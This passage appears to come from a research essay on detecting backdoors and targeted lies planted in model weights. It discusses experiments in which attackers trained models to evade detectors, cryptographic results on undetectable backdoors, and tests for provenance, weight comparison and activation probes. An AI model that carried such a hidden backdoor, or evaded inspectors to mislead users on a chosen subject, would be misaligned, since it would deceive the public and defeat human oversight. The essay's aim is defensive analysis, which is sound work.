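Khilar's experiments show that a detector can help the attacker if it uses the suspect model's weights to choose which layers to examine. The rationale for choosing layers this way is that heavily trained layers are the most likely place for a backdoor. Khilar built three such rules. Low-effort attacks broke two, and the third survived by a margin of only 4%, with a trend that suggested a longer attack would break it too. Khilar settled on a nearly fixed choice of layers, reasoning that anything a detector takes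 from the suspect model gives the attacker something to adjust.

Even that choice failed when an attacker trained the model to evade the detector's formula, and the detector went from recovering two backdoors out of two to recovering none. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the examined places in all eight evasive models, but the detector lost this evidence when it combined the results. A longer list of candidates would have included the trigger, but Khilar didn't measure how many more false alarms it would have produced.

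These experiments were small, with one training run per setting, but they support the general worry that an attacker can run published detectors privately and upload only a model that passes. A checksum from a trusted source doesn't have this weakness, because knowing how it works doesn't help anyone make a tampered model that matches it.

### What the undetectability theorems cover

Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker could defeat every possible detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than guessing. Whether a backdoor meets this definition depends on what the inspector can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) distinguishes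 a black-box inspector, who can only submit inputs and read outputs, from a white-box inspector, who also has every weight and the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box theorem applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, and changes the output if it is. Without the private key, finding an input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree is as hard as forging a signature. The theorem therefore holds even against an inspector who has the original model, as long as they only compare the two models' answers. Comparing the weights would reveal the extra component, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

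Their white-box theorems cover much simpler models, which have one hidden layer and a first set of weights that is random and never trained. The attacker draws those weights from a rigged distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input flips the classification. Detecting the rigging would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The attacker can follow the training procedure exactly and use honest data, tampering only with the source of random numbers.

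In that setting there is no earlier clean model to subtract. The theorems compare the backdoored model with one that an honest trainer might have produced, so they apply to a dishonest developer rather than to someone who alters a published model. If a clean release existed, subtracting it would reveal any later change.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this approach to deeper networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m outputs, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a set range. The attacker plants a secret vector that, when added to any input, changes the input greatly but the output very little.

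Any test's ability to distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one is at most about √(m/n), while the attacker's advantage in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the two values are 0.1 and 2¹⁰⁰, ignoring slower-growing factors. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that, in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key could find more effective adversarial inputs than its owner could. But the first layer of today's language models is trained, so the new theorem doesn't apply to them either.

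*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but its result applies only if honest developers also obfuscate their models, which means scrambling them so that nobody can figure out how they work. The obfuscation this requires is far too slow for practical use, and open-weight developers don't publish obfuscated models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves the theorem most relevant to a tampered copy. The attacker adds a sparse rank-one change, hidden in random noise, to each of the final layers of a trained image classifier. The clean comparison is the same classifier with only the noise added, which the paper proves gives the same answers on nearly all inputs. Telling the two apart is as hard as finding a faint sparse pattern in noisy data, a standard statistical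 problem, and knowing the original weights doesn't make it easier.

An inspector with the original would see immediately that someone had changed the weights. The theorem only rules out an efficient test for whether the change contains a backdoor or is just noise. A company would still be safe if it rejected every unexplained change, but not if it accepted them because fine-tuned or compressed models always have some.

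The proof also concerns the limit as layers grow wider, and the real models were easier to tell apart. On one image dataset, the noise-only version of a ResNet-18 classifier scored 86.8% and the backdoored version averaged 78.3%, so a simple accuracy test would often have exposed the backdoor. A vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same images. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing overall.

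Khilar cites a counterargument by Kaneko about backdoors that an attacker installs by training on poisoned data. The model has to learn the rule that recognises the trigger, so the rule can't be too hard to learn, and an inspector with the weights could reconstruct any rule that training can install. This would exempt ordinary fine-tuning from the impossibility results, though not weights that an attacker calculates directly, as in ROME. Reconstructing the rule could still take a lot of computation.

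Another reason these theorems have limited bearing on deceptive edits is that an inspector doesn't need a secret key to trigger the lie. Questioning a model can't expose the signature backdoor because nobody without the key can produce an input that activates it. But a lie meant for the public has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, which an inspector can also ask. The inspector still has to guess the lie's subject, but cryptography doesn't make that harder.

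### What would change each side's mind

Those who see low-rank deception as a serious threat are worried about an attack that nobody has fully demonstrated. They should worry less if several skilled teams, given months and a free choice of model and method, failed to make a model lie about one subject in ordinary conversation without side effects that routine tests would catch. One success would be enough to show sceptics that the attack is possible, but they would probably want to see a tampered model in circulation whose false answers had benefited someone before accepting that it is a practical danger.

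Advocates of provenance would have to reconsider if investigators traced most tampered models to publishers with valid signatures, since better signing would do little to stop that tampering. Critics who think signatures don't address the main problem could change their minds if fake copies became rare after hubs began rejecting unsigned files and requiring signed records for conversions and merges.

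Resolving the argument over comparing weights requires a much larger trial. It would include several hundred harmless fine-tunes, some trained honestly on the same subjects as the tampered models. Planted examples would make up perhaps 1% of the tampered models' training data. If the detectors couldn't separate the two groups, their supporters would have to accept that weight comparison can suggest what to ask but can't establish tampering. A false-alarm rate reliably below 1%, with most of the tampered models caught, would remove the main objection to the method.

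People who rely on behavioural testing expect a harmful lie to appear when someone asks about the right subject. A clear counterexample would be a model that passed an audit by capable investigators who didn't know which subject it lied about, and then misled ordinary users who asked about that subject in their own words.

Those who favour reading activations have a hard test to pass. A probe fixed in advance, and run on models that someone else has edited, must catch lies that a careful judge of the text misses. In EleutherAI's contest entry, internal signals added very little to what the text alone revealed. If the gain on edited models is no larger, most inspectors would do better to spend their time questioning the model.
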